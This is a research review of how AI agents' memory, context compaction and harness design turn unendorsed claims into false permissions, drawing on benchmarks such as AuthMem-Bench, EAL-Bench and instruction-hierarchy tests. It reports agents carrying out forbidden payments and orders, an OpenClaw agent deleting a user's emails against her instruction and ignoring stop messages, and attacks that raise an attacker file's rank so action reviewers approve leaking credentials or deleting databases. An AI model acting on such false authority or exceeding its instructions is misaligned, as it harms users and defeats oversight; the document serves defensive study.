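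The improvement varied by model, however. With the source-aware instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of the claims and GPT-5.5 upgraded 2.3%, but GPT-5.4 mini still upgraded 29.7%. The test also marked the relevant claim for the models, which a deployed system would not do. Zhan and colleagues did not test the instructions without the mark, so the instructions' effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

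A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged whether each saved entry had lost its source. Zhan and colleagues checked its judgments with two other models on a sample chosen to include many difficult cases. The second judge agreed with the first on 84.6% of the sample. Counting all three judges' votes raised the average upgrade rate only from 17.8% to 18.0%. The main result therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, although all three could make the same mistakes.

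Another limitation is that Zhan and colleagues tested adapted prompts in a common setup, not the memory products themselves. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports a small test of the real software. Kwon told the memory systems, in five casual and tentative wordings, that a fictional employee named Alice had become an administrator. Mem0 and LangMem turned all five into confident statements, while a system that stored the original words did not. When Kwon changed the model that extracted Mem0's memories, each of the four models he tried made the same error on at least four of the five wordings.

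Zep, a product that stores facts as a network and updates them over time, did better with "probably an admin", which it did not save as a plain fact for any of twelve fictional employees. But it removed the attribution from all twelve statements that had one and turned eleven of twelve rumours into plain facts. Zep also kept the original messages, so the source still existed elsewhere in the system. Kwon's few constructed examples cannot show how often this happens in practice, but they make it unlikely that the adapted prompts alone caused the source loss in AuthMem-Bench.

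### What agents do with the saved claim

Zhan and colleagues next tested what happens when an agent reads an entry that has lost its source. They skipped consolidation and gave each of the seven models a prepared entry, followed by the later request. They told the models not to guess missing details for actions that change something, and to ask or refuse if they lacked adequate grounds. Software then checked whether each model's first action used exactly the right tool and values, so this part needed no model as judge.

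| Entry given to the agent | Unauthorised-action rate | Legitimate-action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source removed | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source stated in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |

When the agents had no memory, both rates were zero, so the actions depended on the entry.

The two rates in the first row are almost equal because the agent reads the same entry whether or not the source permitted the action, as in the Seattle example. The level of the rates is more informative. The agents acted in about half the cases, although they could have asked for confirmation every time.

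The second row shows how well agents use a source when they can see it. Stating the source in words reduced unauthorised actions by about 10 percentage points, but the agents still carried out 40.5% of the forbidden requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguished the two versions best, carrying out 22.6% of unauthorised requests and 42.9% of legitimate ones. GPT-5.4 mini barely distinguished them, at 50.6% and 55.1%. Agents distinguished the versions far better when the source was given as a structured authority label than when it was stated in words. A general warning about unreliable memory reduced both kinds of action about equally.

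Kwon's tests suggest that stating a claim's source may do little to restrain an agent if the rest of the sentence still sounds certain. His agents decided whether to give Alice access to a system, and their memory falsely described her as an administrator. On four of the five models, attributing the claim to a user made little or no difference to how often the agent granted access. Adding "probably" reduced unauthorised grants on all five models, to zero on the two Claude models.

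Zhan and colleagues also ran the whole process with Gemini 3.1 Pro both writing the memories and acting on them. Without labels, it saved 139 of the 350 non-authorising claims and acted on 59 of those, for an unauthorised-action rate of 16.9% across all 350. The legitimate-action rate was 39.7%. The unauthorised rate is much lower than in the prepared-memory test mainly because the model did not save most of the claims.

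### From an external procedure to a standing rule

The transition from an external procedure to a standing rule is the closest to a false company policy. In the non-authorising version, the agent encounters a procedure in an outside source, and the user never adopts it. In the authorising version, the user gives the same procedure as a standing instruction. Results for this transition were among the worst at every stage.

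Across the 49 configurations, the models saved 40.0% of the external procedures, and 85.5% of those saved lost their source, the highest proportion for any of the seven transitions. Requiring the model to save the procedure raised the upgrade rate by 44 percentage points over the minimal prompt. Adding the source-aware instructions then lowered it by 77 points, the largest improvement for any transition. The models could evidently preserve a procedure's source when told to, but they seldom did so by default.

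Stating the source also did less to stop agents from acting on a procedure than on an external suggestion. For procedures, agents carried out 58.9% of the forbidden actions with the source removed and 54.0% with it stated, while the rate for permitted actions stayed at 58.0%. For external suggestions, stating the source reduced unauthorised actions from 48.3% to 19.4%.

A possible explanation is that a procedure still reads like an instruction when its source comes before it, while a suggestion sounds optional. This would fit Kwon's results and those of Torres and colleagues, whose assistants often treated politely worded permissions as optional guidelines. Zhan and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

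In the full process with Gemini 3.1 Pro, external procedures led to unauthorised actions in 25 of 50 cases, more than any other transition. Together with third-party reports about the user, they accounted for 47 of the 59 unauthorised actions. The average rate of 16.9% therefore understates the risk for an agent that often reads procedures in outside documents. These counts come from one run with one model and one consolidation prompt, so the rate could be quite different in another system.

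The benchmark labels claims by the role of their source under a fixed policy, which also limits what these results mean for company rules. Its users are customers, and it labels their statements Authorized because most concern their own details and wishes. But a customer cannot set an airline's refund policy, and an employee who uses an accounts agent may have no right to change its approval limit. The finance department's real policy page would arrive through a tool and be labeled Unendorsed. Zhan and colleagues treat the labels as a choice for each deployment and allow separate labels for approved tools. A company would need such labels to distinguish its own policy register from a supplier's guide, and its memory system would have to keep them each time it saved a rule.

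## How an agent's own record-keeping creates permissions nobody gave

Permissions change, so an agent that works from notes has to keep those notes up to date. A finance director might raise an approval limit in March, restrict it to two suppliers in April and withdraw it in May. If the agent misses the May change, or mistakes a colleague's remark for a new permission, its notes will show permission for payments the company doesn't allow.

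Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure how often an agent's own memory makes a forbidden action look permitted when no attacker is involved. They call this endogenous authorization laundering (EAL).

### How EAL-Bench works

The benchmark splits the agent's work between two models. The writer reads messages about who may do what in an organisation and keeps a record of the current permissions. The executor later receives a request and the writer's record, but not the original messages, and decides what to do. A ledger, which is an ordinary program hidden from both models, replays the valid grants, changes and revocations in order and works out whether each requested action is allowed.

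The cases cover procurement, responses to cyberattacks, and financial trading. Each history has 5 to 18 blocks of messages, which include outdated statements and remarks from people who cannot grant permissions. The requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the amount or the category of goods, so that the ledger allows one and forbids the other. An executor that refused everything would therefore fail on half the requests.

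Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors. They used only executors that made no mistakes when given a fully correct record, so that they could trace later failures to the memory.

For a forbidden request, let F mean that the record wrongly permits the action (false authority) and G that the executor carries it out. The share of forbidden requests that go wrong through false authority is then

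P(F and G) = P(F) × P(G | F).

The first factor is how often the writer creates or keeps a false permission, and the second is how often the executor acts on one. The unauthorised-action rate can be slightly higher than the product of the two, because it also counts forbidden actions that the record did not permit.

Both steps occur in the earlier catering example, where the approver narrowed the permission from lunches and coffee to lunches. The company's purchasing system then lists the vendor under lunches and reception refreshments. That category doesn't affect what the buyer may order, but the writer adds it to the stored permission. When a request for $6,000 of reception refreshments arrives, the ledger forbids it but the record permits it, so F has occurred. The executor sees that the vendor, amount and category all match the record and places the order, so G has occurred too. An otherwise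 identical order for lunches would have been allowed throughout.

### What happens when a model updates its notes step by step

Cerruti and colleagues compared storing permissions in free-text memory, which is an ordinary note, with storing them in typed memory, which has fixed fields for details such as the vendor, spending limit, expiry date and source messages. They also compared two ways of writing the memory. A one-pass writer reads the whole history at once, while an incremental writer reads only its previous record and the newest block of messages.

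| Memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance | Average unauthorised-action rate | Average legitimate-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, one pass | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, incremental | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, one pass | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed, incremental | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 27.7% | 94.5% |

With typed memory, incremental writing raised the average unauthorised-action rate from 0.8% to 27.7%. The legitimate-action rate barely changed, so a company that checked only whether the agent completed permitted work would not have noticed the increase.

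An incremental writer cannot reread earlier messages, so it carries its mistakes forward. Writers introduced an error in 10.0% of typed updates, but an incorrect record became fully correct again in only 3.9%. Most errors did not widen anyone's permissions, and some removed permissions people had.

False authority appeared in the record for 25.9% of forbidden requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. Once it was there, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. For finance, multiplying the two rates gives about 45%, close to the measured unauthorised-action rate of 45.9%.

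To check that the memory caused these actions, Cerruti and colleagues replaced each faulty record with a correct one and repeated the request. Unauthorised actions fell from 386 of 390 trials to 1 of 390. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the faulty records were responsible. Switching executors changed the rate of unauthorised actions by at most 0.9 percentage points in any domain.

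The 99.0% figure partly reflects how Cerruti and colleagues chose the executors. A model that often asked for confirmation would have failed their screening test for turning down permitted requests. In AuthMem-Bench, agents could ask or refuse, and they acted on a bare entry only about half the time.

Giving the executor the full history did not reliably solve the problem either. Executors that worked from the original messages carried out none of the forbidden requests in procurement, but 33.6% of them in cybersecurity and 13.0% in finance. In those two domains, a careful record written in one pass was safer than the raw messages.

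Unauthorised-action rates also varied between writers, from 25% to 87.5% in one set of finance runs with typed incremental memory. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the writer, the rate was about 60% in finance but zero in the equivalent procurement runs, so success in one kind of work is weak evidence of success in another.

These percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents would fail, because the histories are synthetic and Cerruti and colleagues refined them to include difficult cases. They also did not test writers from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The comparison between one-pass and incremental writing is more informative, because the same models handled the same histories in both conditions.

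### Repeated rules and failed updates

In procurement and finance, the writers usually erred by treating someone's restatement of a permission as a change to it. For each record, Cerruti and colleagues found the first update after which it permitted a forbidden action, then had three models classify the writer's mistake. Misread restatements accounted for 815 of 819 procurement failures and 442 of 464 finance failures in the ordinary runs.

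In one case, an approver had authorised computing and storage credits up to $9,500. A data migration then copied an old figure of $18,000 into the purchasing system, and two system messages and a note from the vendor-management team mentioned that figure. The writer raised the limit to $18,000 and added managed support to the permission. It cited all three messages, though none of them authorised anything. The executor then placed two orders that the approver's permission did not cover.

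The accounts agent could make the same mistake. Suppose finance lowers the approval limit from $10,000 to $5,000, and a week later a colleague writes that invoices under $10,000 are fine as usual. If the agent records the newest message as the current rule, it will restore the old limit.

Cerruti et al. tested this cause with 108 generated procurement histories. Within each matched group, the histories differed only in how many times colleagues or system messages restated the old permission after the approver changed it.

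False authority appeared for 0.5% of forbidden requests with no restatements, 17.5% with two, and 13.4% with four. The large rise from zero to two shows that restatements can cause the error, but the results do not show that further repetition makes it more likely. Cerruti and colleagues do not explain the lower figure with four. Each writer ran only once on these histories.

How the approver changed a permission may also matter. False authority appeared for 18.5% of requests when the approver amended a permission in place, compared with 6.4% when the approver revoked it and issued a new one. Those histories also differed in other ways, such as their dates and limits, so the gap may have another cause.

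Cybersecurity failures had a different cause. The writer had to update the record through edits, and the memory software rejected edits that were malformed or made the record too long. After two failed attempts, the software kept the old record. If the rejected edit revoked a permission, that permission still appeared to be in force to the executor. Failed updates of this kind caused 503 of the 529 cybersecurity failures.

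In one example, a duty officer withdrew permission to act on one production system and granted it for another. The writer planned the right change, but its first edit tried to delete an item that did not exist and its second exceeded the size limit. The executor later installed a software patch on the system for which permission had been withdrawn. This writer had an extra instruction to record only permissions from authorised approvers. The instruction reduced errors from restatements in the other two domains but made failed updates more common in this one.

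Software can remove withdrawn information more dependably if it tracks what the model derived from each document. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) tested this with hospital medication lists. When a pharmacy record turned out to belong to another patient, the software removed the record or everything derived from it before the agent next used its memory. The two small models tested did not list the withdrawn drug in any of 288 uses. Chu notes that this was expected once the information was gone, so it confirms that the removal worked, not that the models understood the revocation. Existing products may not do this consistently. In a test by Shen and colleagues (2026), cited by Chu, none of five memory systems enforced revocation in every case.

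### How an agent turns its own log into permission

A deployed agent usually logs what it does, and its memory writer may later read that log. This can create a loop in which a logged action, or even a logged refusal, becomes evidence that the action was allowed.

To test this, Cerruti and colleagues added one line stating the executor's decision to the history after each request. The writer updated its record before the next request. They repeated the full set of requests three times and compared the results with a control in which the added lines were neutral notices.

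The writers created 171 permission records that cited nothing except the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 based only on the neutral notices in the control. In one case, someone requested a $5,700 coffee service that the buyer was not allowed to order. The executor correctly passed the request to a person instead of placing the order, and the log recorded the handoff along with the buyer, vendor, category and amount. The writer then created an active permission for exactly that purchase.

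After three rounds, these false records had raised the unauthorised-action rate only slightly, to 2.7 percentage points above the control, while the legitimate-action rate was 14.3 points lower than in the control. In cybersecurity, the memories also lost real permissions, ending with an average of 4.4 active ones per record, compared with 5.8 in the control. Cerruti and colleagues did not establish which log lines caused those losses.

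The small rise in unauthorised actions may depend on the test's short loop. The executor saw the same requests in each round, whereas a company's agent might log thousands of different decisions. The own-log and control runs barely differed until the third round, so the test cannot show whether the difference would keep growing.

### When compaction removes a restriction

Compaction can widen what an agent does by dropping a restriction, even if it adds no permission to the agent's notes. This may have happened in the e-mail deletions of February 2026 mentioned earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.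 Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, during which, she said, the agent lost her original instruction. It trashed and archived hundreds of messages, and she could stop it only by ending its processes on her computer.

Yue's explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not settle it. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the rule, so the reply does not show that the rule survived compaction. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed the instructions of this kind she found in the agent's files, but wondered whether she had missed one. Losing the original rule also cannot fully explain why the agent carried on after she sent new messages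 telling it to stop.

Where Meta's AI Alignment director gave her instruction probably mattered. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction was only in the chat and would have survived if it had been in the agent's MEMORY.md file, where the agent put it after the deletions.

Tests suggest that this kind of loss is common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that an agent given three rules lost about one after the first compaction and about two by the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Task scores hardly changed for the models with the longest contexts, so a benchmark that checks only the finished work could miss the loss.

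A model may also overlook a rule that is still present in a very long context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes that problem from compaction, which deletes the rule, so a more attentive model would not help. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that the consequences can include skipping a check that the user required, such as the accounts agent's second approval.

### When a summary takes the user's place

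A summary can also add a permission if the harness presents the summary as the user's words. Fei, Fei and colleagues studied this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) using Progent, a security tool for agents. Progent has a model read the user's request and list the permitted actions, then blocks all others. It therefore depends on correctly identifying which words came from the user.

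Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex put the compaction summary into the conversation as a user message. Fei and colleagues observed this in all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded. If Progent then looks for the latest user message, it finds the model's summary, which may mix the user's requests with document contents and the agent's unfinished plans.

The researchers tested the effect of this placement on banking tasks in which an attacker had planted a payment instruction. Progent's list of permitted actions grew in 21 of 30 cases when the summary appeared in the user's place, but in none of 28 when the same summaries were presented as tool results. Even after the researchers removed the planted instruction from the summaries, the list still grew in 9 of 16 cases, although it never included the attacker's account.

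Another test closely resembles an ordinary mistake in accounts payable. A user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice contains a different account number, stated as a fact with no instruction. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When Progent used GPT-4o to write its list from the summary, the list allowed payment to the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 59%. Neither model's list ever allowed the payment when Progent worked from the user's own messages instead. In 80 sessions, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini read the summary and Progent also relied on it, and the agent completed the wrong payment in 33 of them.

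Better summaries would not fully solve this. The newer models used for compaction flagged 219 of 220 planted commands as suspicious, but they seldom flagged a false account number stated as data. Fei and colleagues prove a general limit on any system that sees only text and has no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system permits a payment to an account when a legitimate source supplied the account number, and p_A the probability when an attacker supplied it. Then

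p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two situations. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much they differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never overlap. If a false notice looks exactly like a real one and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two situations, the distance is 0 and the system must permit both payments equally often, as in the Seattle example. The bound extends this argument to texts that are similar but not identical.

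These failure rates apply to a modified version of Progent. Progent normally writes the list once, at the first request, so a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request because the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases with the fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 with new lists. A company could avoid the problem by keeping the fixed list, but its agent would then fail at much of its later work.

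The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a report from a Codex user in August 2026 in which a summary misrepresented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user. In October, OpenAI changed the model that reviews Codex's actions so that it attributes compaction summaries to the assistant.

### How true experiences become over-broad rules

An agent can also derive a false rule from real events. Suppose finance waives second approvals during a computer outage, and the accounts agent pays several invoices that way without trouble. If it saves the lesson "Invoices from this supplier need no second approval", the rule also applies when there is no outage.

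*MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested how models turn past experiences into lasting memory. In each test, a model read a set of experiences, wrote a memory from them and then made a new decision. The researchers compared an ordinary history with a version altered in one respect. They counted only decisions that the model got right both without memory and with memory from the ordinary history, so a failure meant that the altered history had led the model to get wrong a decision it could otherwise get right.

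In "scope poisoning," the experiences were all genuine, but the altered history encouraged the model to apply a lesson outside the conditions in which it had worked. In multiple-choice tests of six models, the altered memory led to the wrong decision in between 46.9% of cases (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71.3% (Gemini 3.7 Flash).

The errors occurred mainly where the lesson did not apply. With the altered memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the right decision in 99.4% of cases within the lesson's original conditions but in 26.7% of cases outside them. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 100% and 52.0%. Someone who tested the saved rule only on the kind of task that produced it would conclude that it worked.

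Pan and colleagues designed the altered histories to mislead, and their scenarios were not specifically about permissions. The results show that true experiences can produce an overly broad rule, but not how often an accounts agent would form one on its own.

The choice of which experiences to keep also had a large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the right decision in 96.2% of cases when it formed its memory from the full set of experiences, but in 28.8% when it used a misleading selection of genuine ones. For the accounts agent, the missing experience might be the one time finance sent an invoice back for a second approval.

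Even the order of the experiences could change the agent's decisions. With the same experiences and the same method of updating memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the right decision in 77.5% of cases when the experiences arrived in random order and 42.1% when they arrived in an order chosen to mislead. The size of this effect depended on the method of updating memory and which experience came last. An agent that updates its notes after every task can't control that order, because it depends on when the work comes in.

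## Where recalled memory ranks among a model's instructions

A false approval limit that the harness recalls from memory may contradict the developer's instructions, the user's request or a tool result. Developers train models to resolve such conflicts by ranking the sources. But the usual rankings have no separate level for recalled memory, so an entry's rank depends on where the harness puts it in the model's context.

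### How developers rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. In its usual order, system messages override user messages, and user messages override tool output. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) that this rule covers several kinds of attack. When a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, a user message conflicts with a system message, and when a web page contains a hidden command, tool output conflicts with a user message.

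The model has to learn the ranking in training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wallace and colleagues trained models on artificial examples of conflicting instructions so that the higher-ranked one would prevail. Later researchers have used reinforcement learning or added a signal to the model's input that marks each token's source. Such training makes the model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction, but nothing in the software enforces the ranking.

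OpenAI publishes its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an OpenAI post from March 2026, describes a "chain of command" that gives every policy and instruction an authority level. The chain of command also covers instructions that leave details open, because an agent often has to fill in those details itself. For example, a request to pay an invoice usually doesn't mention whether the payment needs a second approval.

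OpenAI has treated tool output as untrusted since the first edition of its Model Spec (2024). Its rule was that, by default, any instructions in quoted text, file attachments or tool outputs "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The 2025 edition ranked untrusted text last, below guidelines, according to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes tool outputs as having no authority to instruct the model by default.

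Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* names three "principals" whom Claude models serve: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Anthropic wants Claude to give each of them appropriate trust, in a hierarchy that He and colleagues describe as explicitly non-strict. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to fixed rules, but acknowledges that rules make a model harder to manipulate and make most sense where errors have severe consequences. A payment approval limit is well suited to a fixed rule, because the company that sets the limit wants the same answer every time.

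Neither ranking has an obvious place for memory. Zhang and colleagues list five authority levels in the Model Spec (root, system, developer, user and guideline), and Anthropic's principals are companies and people. A memory store can hold statements from all of these sources and from outsiders, so any single rank for the whole store would be wrong for some of its contents. For example, if the store were ranked at user level, a user's saved instruction would be ranked correctly, but a supplier's claim would be ranked too high.

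The published rules also describe how developers want their models to behave, and the models do not always comply. The *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and present tests of how closely models follow it. OpenAI is also still changing the text. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters here because a false approval limit often enters the agent's reasoning as a premise.

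### How a harness can raise a claim's rank

He and colleagues studied how the harness can change a text's rank even when the model makes no mistake. They sort everything a model reads into three levels: tool, user, and "system-effective", which covers anything the harness places above ordinary user messages. The table shows where several coding agents put the files they read.

| Level | Files the harness places there |
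|---|---|
| Tool | Ordinary project files that the agent opens or searches |
| User | CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, AGENTS.md in Codex, GEMINI.md in Gemini CLI |
| System-effective | QWEN.md in Qwen Code, AGENTS.md in Kimi and OpenCode |

The same AGENTS.md file has user rank in Codex and a higher rank in Kimi. A company that switched from Codex to Kimi would raise the rank of every sentence in the file without changing the text.

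He and colleagues define a rise in rank in terms of the content, not the file that holds it. Let P(c) be the level at which content c first reached the agent, and P′(c) the level at which the harness presents it later. An escalation occurs when

P′(c) > P(c).

When the accounts agent reads the $10,000 limit in a supplier's guide, the sentence enters the model's context at tool level. If the agent saves it to a memory file that the harness loads into the system prompt, the sentence appears at the highest level in the next session. The model may then follow the hierarchy correctly and still give a supplier's claim the weight of a developer's instruction.

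To measure how much a higher rank changes behaviour, He and colleagues tested six coding agents on 13 harmful objectives, such as leaking credentials or deleting a database. They first left the attacker's instructions at tool level and tried three known attack methods, with ten attempts for each. None worked on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Qwen Code and OpenCode each carried out one of the 13 objectives, and Gemini CLI carried out seven under the most effective method.

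The results were very different once the text had gained a higher rank. In the main test, an agent passed a task from an attacker's file to a subagent, a second model that does part of the work. The harness presented the task to the subagent as a user message. After this handoff, the attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. Attacks that placed text at the system-effective level succeeded 80.3% of the time. When no one reviewed the agents' actions, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents.

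Automatic review did not prevent this. Three of the agents can have another model check each action against the conversation before it runs, but the attacks still achieved every objective on all three. In one case the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the approval had come from the attacker's file. Fei and colleagues found that Progent similarly treated compaction summaries as the user's words.

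This comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. A subagent also lacks the surrounding text that might have made the main agent suspicious, and the attacks before and after the rise in rank used different wording. The tests also involved commands to run harmful code, whereas a false approval limit is a statement about company policy. The closest tests to stored memory used persistent goals and scheduled tasks, which the harness saves and later presents as user messages. In both cases, He and colleagues reproduced the rise from tool-level to user-level rank.

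### How well models keep the ranking when a conflict is visible

If two conflicting instructions are ranked correctly, a model should follow the higher one. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested how often models do this. They ran 32 model configurations five times each on 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without. In some scenarios, a user asked the model to break a system instruction. In others, a tool result contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's task.

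Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The table shows some of the models. Its last two columns compare results on conflicts with tool output when the system prompt contained no warning and when it contained a detailed one.

| Model | System over user | User over tool | No warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
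| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Models were generally better at following the system prompt when users challenged it than at sticking to the user's task when tool output contained conflicting instructions. Grok 4.20, for example, did well against user challenges but followed many of the instructions in tool results, where a memory search would usually return an entry. A company should therefore test how a model handles conflicting instructions from both users and tools.

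Results also varied with the kind of requirement. Models resisted tool output that tried to make them act without permission in 77.7% of cases on average, but resisted tool output that told them to misreport information in only 45.4%. They obeyed a system instruction to use no tools 53.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one particular tool.

A warning helped Grok 4.20 a great deal and Qwen 3 235B hardly at all. Some of the average improvement may reflect greater caution, since a refusal could count as a pass in many scenarios. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests and found that system prompts affected how readily models refused more than how well they told the two kinds apart. Zhan and colleagues similarly found that, for memory, a general warning reduced permitted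 and forbidden actions about equally. Still, the models in *IH-BENCHMARK* succeeded on 98.3% of the tool tasks that contained no conflict, so they were not simply refusing to work with tools.

A company's rules may need more levels than message roles provide. A group-wide procurement policy, a plant's own procedure and a manager's exception can all arrive as tool output, and a ranking by role gives them all the same rank. Zhang and colleagues tested finer rankings by labelling each instruction with its rank and telling the model which label takes priority. Their 853 tasks have up to 12 levels. About half are programming tasks with conflicting style rules, and the rest come from instructions for 46 real agents.

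None of the 13 models passed half of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. By contrast, OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on some tests with two levels.

Models could get these scores and still resolve most conflicts correctly, because passing a task required following every winning instruction, and the tasks from real agents had almost 13 of them on average. In a more controlled comparison that kept the number of winning instructions fixed, accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower with twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts. The levels and conflicts increased together, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

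GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with reasoning switched off to 60.9% at the high setting. Performance also depended on how the ranks were written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points when Zhang and colleagues replaced labels in which 1 is the highest rank with scores in which the larger number wins, although the order of the instructions had not changed. In all these tests, the model could read each instruction's rank. A recalled memory entry usually has no such label, so the model would have to infer its rank as well as apply it.

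### Where models go wrong

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the step at which models fail when instructions conflict. A model has to notice the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails and produce an answer that follows that decision. The researchers tested three models that write out their reasoning: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. In each test, a system instruction conflicted with a later user message, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between them. When a model gave the wrong answer, an evaluator model read its reasoning to find the first step that had failed.

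Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, especially for rules about the form of the answer. When Qwen3.6 failed without extra exchanges, it had usually identified both instructions but followed the wrong one. At longer distances, it increasingly overlooked the system instruction. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks, its reasoning reached the right decision but its answer broke the rule. Kariyappa and Suh treat written reasoning as evidence rather than a complete record because it may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

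In a smaller test of the effect of distance, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one unrelated exchange and in none after eight. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher instruction, it almost always answered correctly. A real policy at the start of a long session with the accounts agent could likewise lose influence to a memory entry that the harness retrieves just before the payment.

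Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two checks, one that looks for conflicts in the input and one that reviews the draft answer. The better check reduced failures on rules about form by 81–99%, depending on the model. Both checks compare instructions already in the context.

An instruction's wording can also affect whether a model follows it, apart from its rank. Zeng and colleagues report that three older open models followed the system instruction in only 4–18% of conflicts with the user. In another test, the user's message contained both instructions, one introduced with a phrase like "CEO requires" and the other with "Intern requires". The models followed the CEO's instruction in 34–61% of cases. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a memory entry headed "Finance policy:" may have more influence than its rank alone would give it.

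### The $8,200 invoice under a ranking

Suppose the accounts agent has to pay the $8,200 invoice, and its context contains both the false $10,000 limit and the real $5,000 limit. Whether the ranking helps depends on where the harness put each limit.

| False $10,000 limit | Real $5,000 limit | Limit that the ranking favours |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a memory search | Developer's instructions | $5,000 |
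| Memory file loaded into the system prompt | Policy page fetched by a tool | $10,000 |
| Entry in a memory file | Another entry in the same file | Neither |

In the first case, an agent that follows the ranking asks for a second approval. In the second, the wrong limit ranks higher, so a model with a perfect score on the benchmarks could make the payment. The developer can avoid this by stating in the system prompt that the policy page overrides memory. In the third case, the two entries rank equally. Zhang and colleagues told their models to resolve such ties by following the later instruction in the prompt, but the order of memory entries may depend on how the harness sorted its search results rather than on which limit finance set last. Whatever the ranking, the agent could still notice the disagreement and ask someone.

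A false limit that is too strict causes less trouble than one that is too loose. Kariyappa and Suh count two instructions as conflicting when following one would violate the other. If the false entry required a second approval above $2,000, the agent could get one for a $3,000 invoice without breaking the real policy, though this would take some extra time. A false entry that loosens the limit does conflict with the real policy.

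Now suppose the real policy is missing from the context. Kariyappa and Suh define the instructions a model should follow as a set. Let I(C) be all the instructions in context C. The active set, A(C), leaves out those that a conflicting instruction of higher rank overrides:

A(C) = I(C) \ {i ∈ I(C) : some j ∈ I(C) outranks i and conflicts with i}.

The $10,000 rule would leave the active set only if the context contained a higher-ranked instruction j that conflicts with it. The $5,000 policy is such an instruction, but it isn't in the context, so the false rule remains active even if it has the lowest rank. A separate check for conflicts would also find nothing.

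The definition of a conflict also counts any action that goes beyond what higher-ranked instructions authorised. That would stop an agent from paying an invoice that nobody had asked it to pay. Here, though, the user has asked for the payment, and no one in the context has mentioned that it requires the missing approval.

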